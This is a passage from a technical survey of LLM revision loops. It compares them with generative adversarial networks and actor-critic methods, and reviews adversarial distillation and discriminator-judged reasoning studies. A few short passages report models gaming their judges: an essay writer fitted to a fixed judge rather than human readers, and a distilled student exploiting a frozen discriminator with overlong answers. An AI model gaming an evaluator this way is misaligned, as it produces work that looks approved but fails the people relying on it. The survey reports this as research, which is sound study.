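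*CyberCorrect* (2026) sets the number of rounds during the run. Its evaluator scores how severe each draft's faults are. If a revision raises the score by more than a set margin, the program discards it and continues from the previous draft. If an answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, the program treats the loop as going back and forth, stops, and returns the stored draft with the least severe faults. It also stops when the severity barely changes between rounds. This last rule is risky on its own, since two drafts in a row can be equally bad.

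### Another revision or a fresh start

The budget for five rounds could also pay for several independent attempts. Suppose that half of first drafts are right, a revision corrects 30% of wrong drafts, and the evaluator never makes a mistake. With one draft and two revisions, the chance of a right result is

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.7^2 = 75.5\%$$

The chance that at least one of three fresh drafts succeeds is $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$, provided that each draft has a 50% chance of success on every task. If the generator instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, fresh drafts would never get beyond 50%, while revision would still reach 75.5%. The choice between them depends on whether a new attempt at a failed task is more likely to succeed than a revision of the failed draft.

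Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two on competition mathematics and programming, with up to eight solutions per problem. Fresh attempts, with a vote or a set of tests to choose among them, did better than a chain of revisions. The team at Google DeepMind then tested three explanations:

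- The choice among several answers might account for the advantage. Applying the same choice to the drafts in a chain narrowed the gap on programming tasks, partly because it recovered correct early programs that later revisions had broken, but it did not close it.
- Long inputs might confuse the model. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt made no real difference to accuracy.
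- Revisions might explore too little. This had the most support. Drafts in a chain were more alike than independent drafts, and models spent far fewer tokens on thinking once they had an earlier solution in front of them.

In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with nearly the same wrong argument each time. The correct answer was 735. Most of these chains had no separate evaluator, and the model was only prompted to answer again or to look for problems in its own work. In one version of the programming test, the model received error messages from failed tests, but fresh attempts still did better.

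Other results favor revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that successive refinement beat parallel attempts by 6.6 to 8.9 points on graduate-level science questions. That experiment gave both methods the same number of tokens, while Gu and colleagues gave them the same number of solutions. Matching the number of solutions puts revision at a disadvantage, because later revisions in a chain involve less thinking and eight revisions therefore use fewer tokens than eight fresh attempts. The models and tasks also differed, so the way the methods were matched probably doesn't fully explain the conflicting results.

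When a verifier gives feedback, the choice between revising an answer and starting afresh may depend on the budget. *ReAPO* (2026) compared fresh attempts by a small model with pairs of attempts in which the second followed feedback on the first. Fresh attempts did slightly better when only a few were allowed. At very large budgets, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 fresh attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a budget over parallel runs helped most on questions that a model can answer in one piece, and least on tasks such as software repair, where it has to build up a working state over many steps. A new attempt at such a task has to repeat all the earlier work.

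A loop can combine the two methods. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) runs several long chains of revisions from separate starts and takes a majority vote over their final answers. The vote can be right even if each revision is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one, because the right answers all agree and the wrong ones tend to differ. Voting works for a number but not for a report, since two good reports will not match word for word. For longer work, a program can allow two or three revisions, start again from the task if the same criteria still fail, and have the evaluator compare the best draft from each start. Huang and Yang's system does something similar when it abandons a proof and begins another run.

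### What to return at the cap

When the cap ends a run, the evaluator has just rejected the current draft, and its last objections are often the most useful information the program has. A good result therefore includes the best draft, clearly labelled as unapproved, along with the criteria it still fails and the evidence for each failure. For the bus report, this might be a finished text with a note that the council has no weekend passenger counts. A reader can use the report, and the developer can learn from the note that the criterion was impossible to meet.

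Sometimes the loop should return no draft. A proof with a critical error is invalid, so Huang and Yang want their system to report that it failed to find a proof. The same applies to a program that will run without anyone reading it. Returning a flawed draft makes sense only if the recipient can see the flaws and work around them.

On Anthropic's service, the evaluator doesn't check changes that the generator makes to the files in the closing turn, so a developer who wants the version it checked should save a copy before then. The session keeps its history, and the user can continue it as a conversation or start another series of rounds by setting a new outcome. Another series is worthwhile if the number of failed criteria was still falling when the cap ended the run. If the same criterion failed in every round, the user should first correct the rubric or supply the missing evidence.

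## How far the comparison with generative adversarial networks holds

People often compare revision loops with generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method from 2014 for training a neural network to produce realistic images. GANs inspired Rajasekaran's website-design loop at Anthropic. In both, one model makes something, another judges it, and the first uses that judgment to produce something better. But training a GAN changes the weights of both models, while the loops described so far change only a draft. A developer who borrows ideas from GANs therefore needs to know which of those ideas depend on training.

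### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a sample, such as a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator $D$ receives a picture, either from a collection of real ones or from the generator, and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Competition improves both until nobody can tell the forged notes from genuine ones.

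Training pulls one quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real pictures and $p_z$ is the distribution of the random numbers. The average over real pictures is high when the discriminator gives them values near 1, and the average over generated pictures is high when it gives them values near 0. The discriminator's updates raise $V$ and the generator's updates lower it, which they can do only if the discriminator starts to give generated pictures values closer to 1, as if they were real.

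The program alternates between two steps:

1. It takes a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to raise $V$.
2. It generates a new batch and adjusts the generator's weights slightly to lower $V$, while the discriminator stays fixed.

The program can update the discriminator several times for each generator update, but Goodfellow and colleagues did so only once because that was cheapest.

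The best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Suppose the generator stays fixed, and let $p_{\text{gen}}$ be the distribution of its pictures. For any one picture $x$, the discriminator's output contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D)$ to $V$. This is largest where its derivative is zero, which means $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D = p_{\text{gen}}(x)/(1 - D)$, so

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

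The discriminator's best output is 0.75 for a picture that is three times as likely among the real data as among the generated data, and 1 for a real picture that the generator never produces. When the two distributions are identical, the best output is one half for every picture, and $V$ equals $\log\tfrac12 + \log\tfrac12 = -\log 4$. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value any generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that only a perfect copy of the real distribution reaches it.

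"Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its best output before every generator update and each update changes the generator's distribution directly. Practical GANs meet neither condition, because training adjusts the weights of both networks in small steps.

### The two systems side by side

| | GAN | Revision loop with fixed models |
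|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights of both networks, over many updates | One draft, over a few rounds |
| What the judge knows | Real samples, which it learns to tell from generated ones | A rubric and whatever evidence it can look up |
| What returns to the generator | The derivatives of the discriminator's score | Words, usually with a verdict |
| Aims | Opposed | Shared: a draft that meets the rubric |
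| What counts as finished | The discriminator can do no better than one half | The evaluator approves, or the rounds run out |
| What remains afterward | A generator that can make new samples alone | A finished draft and an unchanged generator |

A GAN and a revision loop end in almost opposite conditions. A GAN has succeeded when the discriminator's output no longer carries any information. In a revision loop, the evaluator's verdict matters most at the end, and an evaluator that approved or rejected at random would be useless.

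The discriminator and the evaluator also learn about good work in different ways. A discriminator sees real samples throughout its training, and the first term of $V$ penalizes it for giving them low scores. Without that term, the best discriminator would output 0 for everything. An evaluator told only to find faults is in much the same position, because nothing in its prompt discourages false objections. The most useful lesson a developer can take from a GAN may be to supply an equivalent of real samples. The closest ones in a revision loop are examples that people have already graded, like those Rajasekaran gave the evaluator, or tests on work known to be good, which expose false rejections.

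A GAN's generator never sees the real samples. Goodfellow points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that it learns about them only through the discriminator, so it has no opportunity to copy them. A developer who followed the analogy strictly would hide the rubric from the generator. That can make sense for a test that the generator might otherwise learn to game, but it usually withholds information the generator could use. In Rajasekaran's experiment, the generator and the evaluator both received the criteria, and even the first drafts improved.

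### Derivatives, scores and written defects

A discriminator outputs only a number, so it might seem that an evaluator that returns a score is the closest match. But a GAN's generator learns from more than the number. Let $s$ be the discriminator's score for a generated picture $x$, and let $\theta$ be the generator's weights. The program calculates

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x} \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

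The factor $\partial s/\partial x$ gives how much, and in which direction, changing each value in the picture would change the discriminator's score for how real the picture looks. The factor $\partial x/\partial\theta$ gives how each of those values changes with the generator's weights. Multiplied together, they give a direction in which to change every weight.

A color picture of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. If the generator received only a score of 0.3 for the picture, it would have no way to determine which numbers to change. It could change one number at a time and get a new score after each change, but that would take more than 12,000 evaluations to work out one small step. In the tutorial, Goodfellow describes GAN training as a strange kind of reinforcement learning, in which the learner observes the gradient of the reward (its list of derivatives) as well as the reward.

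In a revision loop, a written description of a defect plays the role that the derivative plays in a GAN. The comment "Paragraph 3 gives no figures for the rise in ridership" gives the generator a place to revise and a direction for the change, while "6 out of 10" provides neither. Written comments therefore make an evaluator's guidance more like a discriminator's than a score alone does.

Several systems use this correspondence deliberately. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which improves research proposals, builds on a technique called textual gradients. For each criterion that a proposal fails, its judge returns the offending passage, a description of the problem and a small corrective edit. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) similarly argues that reducing a critique to a number discards most of its information.

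*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) tested a loop built on the same idea. A model proposes a new version of a text, and an evaluator compares it with the best version so far, picks the better one and explains why. The explanations accumulate in the model's prompt, while its weights stay fixed. On four sets of tasks, the loop improved the prompts of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to an average score of 62.4. GEPA, another method that uses written reflection, averaged 61.3, and two methods guided by scores averaged 55.1 and 51.1. The written explanations can't explain the whole gap between the loop and the score-guided methods, because the methods differ in other ways too. The one that averaged 51.1, for example, trained the model's weights instead of editing its prompts.

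Lee and colleagues stress that written feedback is "not a literal gradient". It is approximate and sometimes contradictory, and it does not guarantee that the loop will converge. They proved that directional feedback can make a search much faster than scores alone, but only under idealized assumptions that they offer as motivation.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found a more serious problem with the comparison. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its own prompts by studying its answers to practice questions, then replaced the answer key with wrong answers. If the feedback worked like a derivative, the wrong key should have made the prompts worse, but accuracy did not fall significantly on any of three sets of questions, which covered science, logic puzzles and invented arithmetic. Leaving out the answer key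 did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles, at least when the program adopted each new prompt without testing it first.

In another version, Melcer and colleagues improved a critic's prompt alongside the generator's, which they liken to two adversarial networks. Wrong answers again did no significant harm. They suspect that this kind of optimization mostly teaches general habits, such as reasoning before answering or staying within the length limit, and rarely teaches lessons from particular questions.

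Their tests could have missed moderate effects, since the main comparisons had only about a 79% chance of detecting even a large one. They also studied prompts that a model uses for many questions, while a revision loop works on one draft. The content of the feedback clearly matters there, as Yen and colleagues found when they let the critic see the rubric. Written descriptions of defects guide revision, but the generator has to understand them, and the mathematics of derivatives doesn't guarantee that they will help.

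There are three other differences that affect how a loop behaves:

- A derivative has a size, which helps the program decide how far to move. A comment has none, so the generator may rewrite a whole page in response to a complaint about one sentence.
- A derivative is exact about the discriminator's score, though not about whether the picture is good. A comment can name the wrong defect even when the verdict is right, as GPT-5.4 did with the faulty hardware reset.
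- A derivative describes only tiny changes. Written feedback can lead to a completely different design, such as the museum website that became a three-dimensional gallery.

The limit to tiny changes also explains why the original GAN can't write a report. Its generator has to produce output that can vary smoothly, and there is no word one percent of the way from "rose" to "fell". Goodfellow's tutorial lists text as an unsolved problem for this reason. Written feedback avoids the problem because the generator in a revision loop can replace the word.

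### When the judge is too strong

Early in training, a GAN's pictures look nothing like real ones and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. This can leave the generator with almost nothing to learn from. To see why, let $a$ be the number that the discriminator calculates just before converting it to a probability with $D = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$. The original objective has the generator minimize $\log(1 - D)$. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximizing $\log D$ instead, which is the same as minimizing $-\log D$. The derivatives of the two losses are

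$$\frac{d}{da}\log(1 - D) = -D \qquad \frac{d}{da}(-\log D) = -(1 - D)$$

Both are negative, so both losses push the generator toward a higher score, but the strength of the push differs:

| Discriminator's output for a generated picture | Signal under the original loss | Signal under the modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

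Under the original loss, the generator learns least when its pictures are worst. Under the modified loss, it learns most when they are worst, and training should still settle at the same point.

The table covers only the last step of the calculation, and the full gradient also depends on how $a$ changes with the picture. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that this part can fail too. Real and generated pictures each occupy a thin slice of the space of all possible pictures, and the slices barely overlap. A perfect discriminator can therefore exist, and its output is flat around nearly every sample, so it gives no direction. If the actual discriminator is within a small distance $\epsilon$ of that perfect one, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

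$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}$$

where $M$ depends on the generator. The better the discriminator, the weaker the signal.

To check this, Arjovsky and Bottou partly trained a GAN, froze its generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank rapidly, in the best case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator updates. Under the modified loss, the gradient grew but became noisy, and updates based on it made the pictures noticeably worse.

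A revision loop has a similar problem if a strict evaluator returns only a verdict or a score. When five drafts in a row score 0, the scores don't show which came closest to passing. An evaluator that names defects avoids this problem, because its comments can be just as informative when a draft is far from acceptable.

Goodfellow argues in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, and that developers should fix a vanishing gradient with a better loss rather than a weaker discriminator. Likewise, if the generator in an evaluator loop makes no progress, the developer should check whether the feedback is informative before lowering the evaluator's standard.

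The comparison covers only justified strictness. A discriminator correctly rejects the first crude pictures, and if the gradient vanishes, the generator at worst stops improving. An evaluator can also be too strict because it reports defects that don't exist, and more detailed feedback then only makes its false objections more persuasive.

### Cycles in GANs and in revision loops

Training one network normally means going downhill on a single measure of error. In a GAN, a step that is downhill for one network can be uphill for the other. Goodfellow illustrates this in the tutorial with a very small game. One player controls $x$ and wants the product $xy$ to be small, and the other controls $y$ and wants it to be large. The game is in balance at $x = y = 0$. If both players take a step of size $h$ at the same time, their new positions are

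$$x' = x - hy \qquad y' = y + hx$$

Squaring and adding gives the new distance from the balance point:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Every step multiplies the players' distance from the balance point by $\sqrt{1 + h^2}$. With $h = 0.1$, they circle the point about once every 63 steps and are 64% further away after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but even with infinitely small steps the players would circle the balance point without getting closer, although each move is a sensible response to the other player's position.

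In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) found the same behavior in what is probably the simplest possible GAN. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its samples at one number $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope $\psi$. Updating both simultaneously moves $\theta$ and $\psi$ away from equilibrium, whatever the step size $h$. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies their distance from it by about $\sqrt{1 + h^2 f'(0)^2}$, where $f$ is the function that defines the loss. The $xy$ game is the case $f(t) = t$. When the two networks took turns, the spiral became a stable cycle.

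The discriminator's slope keeps the generator from settling on the real data. It pushes the generator toward the data and gets steeper as the generator approaches, so it is steepest when the generator arrives and pushes it past. The slope then has to reverse, and the generator overshoots again from the other side. Even a generator that starts exactly on the real data will move off it if the discriminator has any slope there.

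To prevent cycling, Mescheder and colleagues recommend penalizing the discriminator for being steep near the data. In the $xy$ game, this changes the second player's step to $y' = y + h(x - \gamma y)$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $h = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and a start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$, the distance from the equilibrium falls to less than 1% of its starting value after 100 steps. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, training with such penalties converges for GANs in general if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and takes small enough steps. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar guarantee for a newer loss and presents a network that beat StyleGAN2, a well-known image generator, on several datasets. Endless cycling is therefore an avoidable risk of GAN training.

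The bus report alternated between being too long and lacking an explanation only because the generator dealt with one criterion at a time. This looks like the $xy$ game, but the GAN cycle requires both players to move. If $y$ stays at 1, $x$ falls by $h$ at every step and never turns back. In a revision loop, the evaluator's weights and rubric stay the same.

The remedies therefore differ. A penalty on the discriminator's slope works because it steadies one of two players that are both changing. For the bus report, the generator has to consider the word limit and the missing explanation together, so the program should show it every criterion in each round. The failed runs that Jiang, Liu and colleagues examined also suggest a different mechanism, because they often got stuck on one draft, while the players in the $xy$ game keep moving unless they are exactly at the balance point.

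An evaluator that keeps finding minor faults in good work is a better counterpart to a discriminator that is still steep at the real data. In both cases, the corrections don't shrink as the output approaches the target, and they can push it away again. Rejecting work only for serious defects has roughly the effect of the slope penalty, because it reduces the corrections near the target. This is only a resemblance, because the convergence proofs are about small steps along derivatives. A developer can't use them to predict whether a loop will finish or how many rounds it will need.

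### Mode collapse and designs that look alike

A GAN's generator may also learn to produce only a few kinds of picture. Researchers call this mode collapse. A mode is one of the clusters that make up the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues called the problem "the Helvetica scenario" in 2014. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, and a generator with partial collapse might make many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

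One explanation is that the generator adapts to the current discriminator. If the discriminator were fixed, the generator's best response would be to turn every input into the one picture the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that picture, and the generator moves on to another. In a toy example with several clusters of points, the generator jumped from cluster to cluster and never covered them all.

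Researchers have disagreed about whether the loss causes mode collapse. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with the best possible discriminator, the modified loss penalizes the generator heavily for unrealistic pictures but very little for leaving out whole kinds of real ones. In the tutorial, Goodfellow doubted that this was the main cause, because GANs trained with other losses collapsed too. He attributed the problem to the training procedure. Later work supports the view that training matters. When Mescheder and colleagues trained generators on large image collections, ordinary training quickly collapsed, while adding a penalty on the discriminator's slope kept it stable. Huang and colleagues designed a loss that was also meant to prevent mode collapse.

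Rajasekaran noticed something similar when the phrase "museum quality" in the criteria made Anthropic's website designs look more alike. Rajasekaran did not measure the similarity, and the cause was probably different. The generator received the phrase before any feedback, so it might have made similar websites even without an evaluator.

Repetitive output is also a different kind of failure in the two systems. A GAN is trained to reproduce the variety of the real data, so a collapsed generator has failed at what it was trained to do. A revision loop produces one website per run, and each site can meet the rubric even if the next ten look just like it. That repetition would matter to a design agency, though it may not matter to a client who needs only one site.

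A discriminator that sees one sample at a time can't detect that all the samples are alike. GAN researchers addressed this with minibatch features, which let the discriminator compare each picture with others from the same batch. An evaluator could similarly see the last ten designs and judge the new one partly on whether it differs from them. A simpler first step would be to remove the phrase that describes a particular look.

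The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues is a closer counterpart to a generator adapting to a discriminator that is no longer updated. The model writing the essays came to suit one fixed judge better than it suited human readers. In a GAN, the discriminator would have learned to reject the new essays. In a revision loop with fixed models, the judge isn't trained, so it improves only if a person changes it, as Rajasekaran did by rewriting the evaluator's prompt.

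### Author and editor, actor and critic

Schluntz and Zhang, the developers who named the evaluator-optimizer loop, compare it to the way a human writer revises a document until it is polished. The software company Latitude repeats this description in its documentation. If another person checks the document, the loop is more like an author working with an editor.

Reinforcement learning also pairs two roles, the actor and the critic. The actor chooses actions, and the critic learns to predict how much reward will follow. The actor then shifts toward actions that the critic rates highly. The two aims, accurate prediction for the critic and more reward for the actor, normally complement each other.

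Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that a GAN is an unusual case of an actor-critic method. The actor's action is to generate a picture. The environment then shows the critic either that picture or a real one, at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the picture is real. The actor has no information about which picture will be shown, and its output can't affect the reward. The critic isn't given this information and learns which features of a picture go with a reward. The actor copies those features, the reward does not rise, and the critic stops associating them with a reward. The two become opponents only because the actor can't influence the reward.

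In a revision loop, the generator does have influence. If it adds the missing passenger figures, the report meets the criterion, and an accurate evaluator should not object again. Improvements by a GAN's generator don't have this lasting effect, because the discriminator learns from each one and becomes harder to fool. By this reasoning, a revision loop resembles an ordinary, cooperative actor and critic. But the actor and critic both learn over many attempts, and neither model in the loop does.

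| Feature of a revision loop | GAN | Actor and critic | Author and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model makes and another judges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The two have compatible aims | No | Usually | Usually |
| Feedback comes in words | No | No | Yes |
| The work is one draft | No | No | Yes |
| Neither side has to learn during the run | No | No | Yes |
| The judge's approval ends the process | No | No | Yes |

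A generator and evaluator loop is most like an author working with an editor, though this comparison can mislead too. Two copies of one model don't differ in knowledge and habits as two people do, and a fresh evaluator lacks an editor's memory of what they accepted last week.

In the tutorial, Goodfellow suggested that the discriminator resembles a teacher more than an adversary, because it freely passes on what it has learned about the real data. He added that this view had not changed the mathematics. This view brings the GAN closer to the editor, but the discriminator's training still rewards it for telling generated pictures from real ones, however good the generated ones are.

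The case for keeping the GAN comparison is that it has been productive. Rajasekaran started from it and built a loop that found serious defects in working software. The comparison draws attention to the judge, which the image of a writer polishing a draft does not. GAN research also suggests several practical measures, such as giving the judge examples of good work and comparing outputs with one another. The comparison is also a good reason to give feedback that indicates how the output should change.

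The comparison is a poor guide to how the loop runs. Someone who takes it literally may expect the generator to become more skilled with every round, or may allow far too many rounds, hoping the two models will reach an equilibrium. They may also instruct the evaluator to defeat the generator, which encourages false objections. When the models stay fixed, it works better to write the evaluator's instructions as if for a good editor, who asks for the changes that matter and stops when the piece is ready.

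## Systems that train the generator and the evaluator together

Since late 2025, several research groups have trained the generator and the evaluator of a language-model system together, updating the weights of both, as in a GAN. The groups that wanted the two to compete first had to solve a problem that image GANs don't have.

### From a score to a reward

The original GAN couldn't handle text, because words don't vary smoothly as pixels do. A language model's next-word probabilities do change smoothly with its weights, but the model then draws one word at random, and derivatives can't be passed back through that step. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The discriminator's score serves as the reward.

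Most of these systems use a method called GRPO. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of answers, the discriminator gives them the scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the program compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This requires only the derivative of the answer's probability, which the program can calculate. Four answers that score 1, 2, 2 and 3 get $A_i$ values of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. These values show which answers scored best, but not which words raised or lowered the scores.

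### Generative adversarial distillation

Distillation means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the teacher is a commercial product that returns only text, developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, so the student never gets feedback on its own. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, added that feedback with a method they call generative adversarial distillation. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and its answers to about 200,000 chat prompts took the place of a GAN's real pictures. The discriminator began as a copy of the student, with an extra part that turns an answer into a score. Training went as follows:

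1. In a warm-up pass through the data, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's.
2. The student then writes eight answers to each prompt in a new batch.
3. The discriminator scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the student toward the ones with higher scores.
4. The discriminator trains on the same answers, each paired with the teacher's answer to that prompt.
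5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for two more passes through the data.

As in a GAN, both models pull on one quantity:

$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(G(x))\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $D$ is the discriminator's score, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. The discriminator lowers this quantity by widening the gap between the teacher's and student's scores, and the student raises it by narrowing that gap.

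Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derived the best possible score for an answer $y$:

$$D^*(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

This is the same log ratio of real to generated data that determines the best output of a GAN's discriminator. If the student matched the teacher exactly, every answer would get the same score and the student would have nothing left to learn.

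Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o score the students' answers against its own, with 50 meaning that the two were equally good. On held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, the teacher scored 51.7 and the students scored as follows:

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
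| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

On three other sets of prompts, plain fine-tuning helped little and sometimes hurt, while adversarial distillation improved every student. In almost all comparisons, human raters preferred the adversarially distilled students' answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. The 14B student's lead over its teacher is less convincing, because its answers were a third longer than the teacher's, which may have raised its score, and because the team chose the saved version of each model with the highest GPT-4o score.

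Both the student and the discriminator needed a warm-up. Without the student's warm-up, the 7B model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, probably because the discriminator could recognize its answers too easily, which resembles the GAN problem of a discriminator that is too strong early in training. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the score was 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning.

Ye and colleagues also tested a discriminator that they trained on the answers of a warmed-up student, then froze and used as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student had begun to exploit it with answers as long as 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for the whole run.

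A discriminator that keeps learning can forget a fault that the student has stopped showing but could show again, because it sees only the student's latest answers. Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps. This raised average scores by 1 to 2 points over the original method, with two students and three judge models. In the one run they report in detail, the discriminator did worse than chance once, compared with six times under the original method.

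*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies another weakness: the discriminator's objective rewards it for separating teacher from student, but not for telling the student's own answers apart. Its scores for those answers can become nearly equal. Under the GRPO formula, scores of 1.99, 2, 2 and 2.01 produce the same values of $A_i$ as 1, 2, 2 and 3, so a little noise can determine which answers the student learns to repeat.

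### Learning right answers from examples

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a discriminator could teach a model to answer correctly as well as to imitate style. The discriminator learned to distinguish reference answers from generated ones without seeing the reasoning behind either. Its estimate of whether an answer was a reference answer was the generator's only reward. On four-digit multiplication, the generator reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for training with an exact checker and 0.5% for fine-tuning on the reference answers. As the generator improved, the discriminator's accuracy approached 50%, or chance level, as it should by the end of GAN training.

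The adversarial method was not always the best choice. It reached 81.6% at working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text code for its structure, while fine-tuning reached 94.5%.

### Discriminators that judge reasoning

The *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University, judges the reasoning itself. It divides a solution to a math problem into slices of about 320 tokens, and the discriminator decides whether each one is sound. The reasoner's reward adds the average of these verdicts to a point for a correct final answer:

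$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here $R_{\text{answer}}$ and each slice verdict $s_i$ are 0 or 1. A solution with the wrong answer but eight sound slices out of ten earns 0.8, so the reasoner can learn even from a group of attempts that all gave wrong answers.

One slice of the reasoner's output addressed which numbers can be written as the difference of two positive squares. It claimed that every multiple of 4 can. The discriminator rejected this claim, giving 4 as a counterexample in its explanation. The discriminator accepted the similar claim that every odd number can be written this way, although that is false for 1. The explanations are mainly for human readers, and only the verdict affects training. The program cuts off the discriminator's output after 128 tokens.

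The discriminator earns one reward for telling generated slices from reference slices, as in a GAN, and another, with half the weight, when its verdicts agree with whether the final answer was right. These can conflict, because the first gives the discriminator a reason to reject a perfectly sound slice if the reasoner wrote it. They still worked better together than separately. The scores below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 competition:

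| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 54.0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 56.3% |
| With an ordinary model as a fixed critic | 56.7% |
| With a discriminator fine-tuned for slices, then fixed | 58.6% |
| With the same discriminator still learning | 61.3% |

Letting the discriminator learn added 2.7 points, slightly more than the fixed version had added to ordinary reinforcement learning. On 30 problems, 2.7 points is less than one more correct answer, although Liu and colleagues averaged their results over 30 runs.

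Some companies hide the full reasoning of their models, which makes the answers less useful for training other models. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trains a generator to take a question and its answer and write a chain of reasoning that could connect them, in the style of the Qwen models. A critic learns to distinguish these traces from ones that a Qwen model produced.

Wang first used a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned shortcuts for recognizing generated traces. It scored well on held-out pairs, but its verdicts gave the generator nothing to learn from. High held-out accuracy therefore does not prove that a critic can help a generator improve. Wang does not describe the shortcuts or give figures for this failure.

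The final version had a critic at least as large as the generator, and Wang stopped the critic's initial training once it could separate the two kinds of trace by a modest margin. Wang then trained the two models together for five rounds, with 5,000 generated traces in each. The critic was trained on the generated traces it had misclassified as genuine. The generator was trained on preference pairs made from the rest, presumably with the genuine trace as the preferred one.

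GPT-6.1 Sol, which took no part in this training, estimated how likely each trace was to be genuine. Its average estimate rose from 0.54 to 0.68 for generated traces, compared with 0.66 for genuine ones. When the critic chose the best of four generated traces, the average was 0.82. This is higher than the average for genuine traces, so the critic was probably selecting the traces that looked most typical. The scores don't measure whether the reasoning is correct.

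The other studies disagree on how large a discriminator should be. Bou and colleagues got better results with larger ones. On Countdown-Code, where a model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, accuracy was 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter discriminator and 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. In the distillation experiments, a discriminator larger than the student made the results slightly worse. Liu and colleagues used one about a fifth of the reasoner's size without trouble, but it read only short slices, and the reasoner also learned from the final answers. Size may matter less than whether the discriminator beats the generator too easily. When the discriminator's accuracy is above a threshold, Bou and colleagues' program skips most of its updates.

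### Critics that earn their reward from the revision

In cooperative training, the critic earns a reward when its feedback leads to better work. This is much closer to what a revision loop needs, but the obvious way to do it has a flaw. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained a critic to comment on math solutions, while the model that wrote and revised them stayed fixed. They first tried three rewards that depended only on the outcome:

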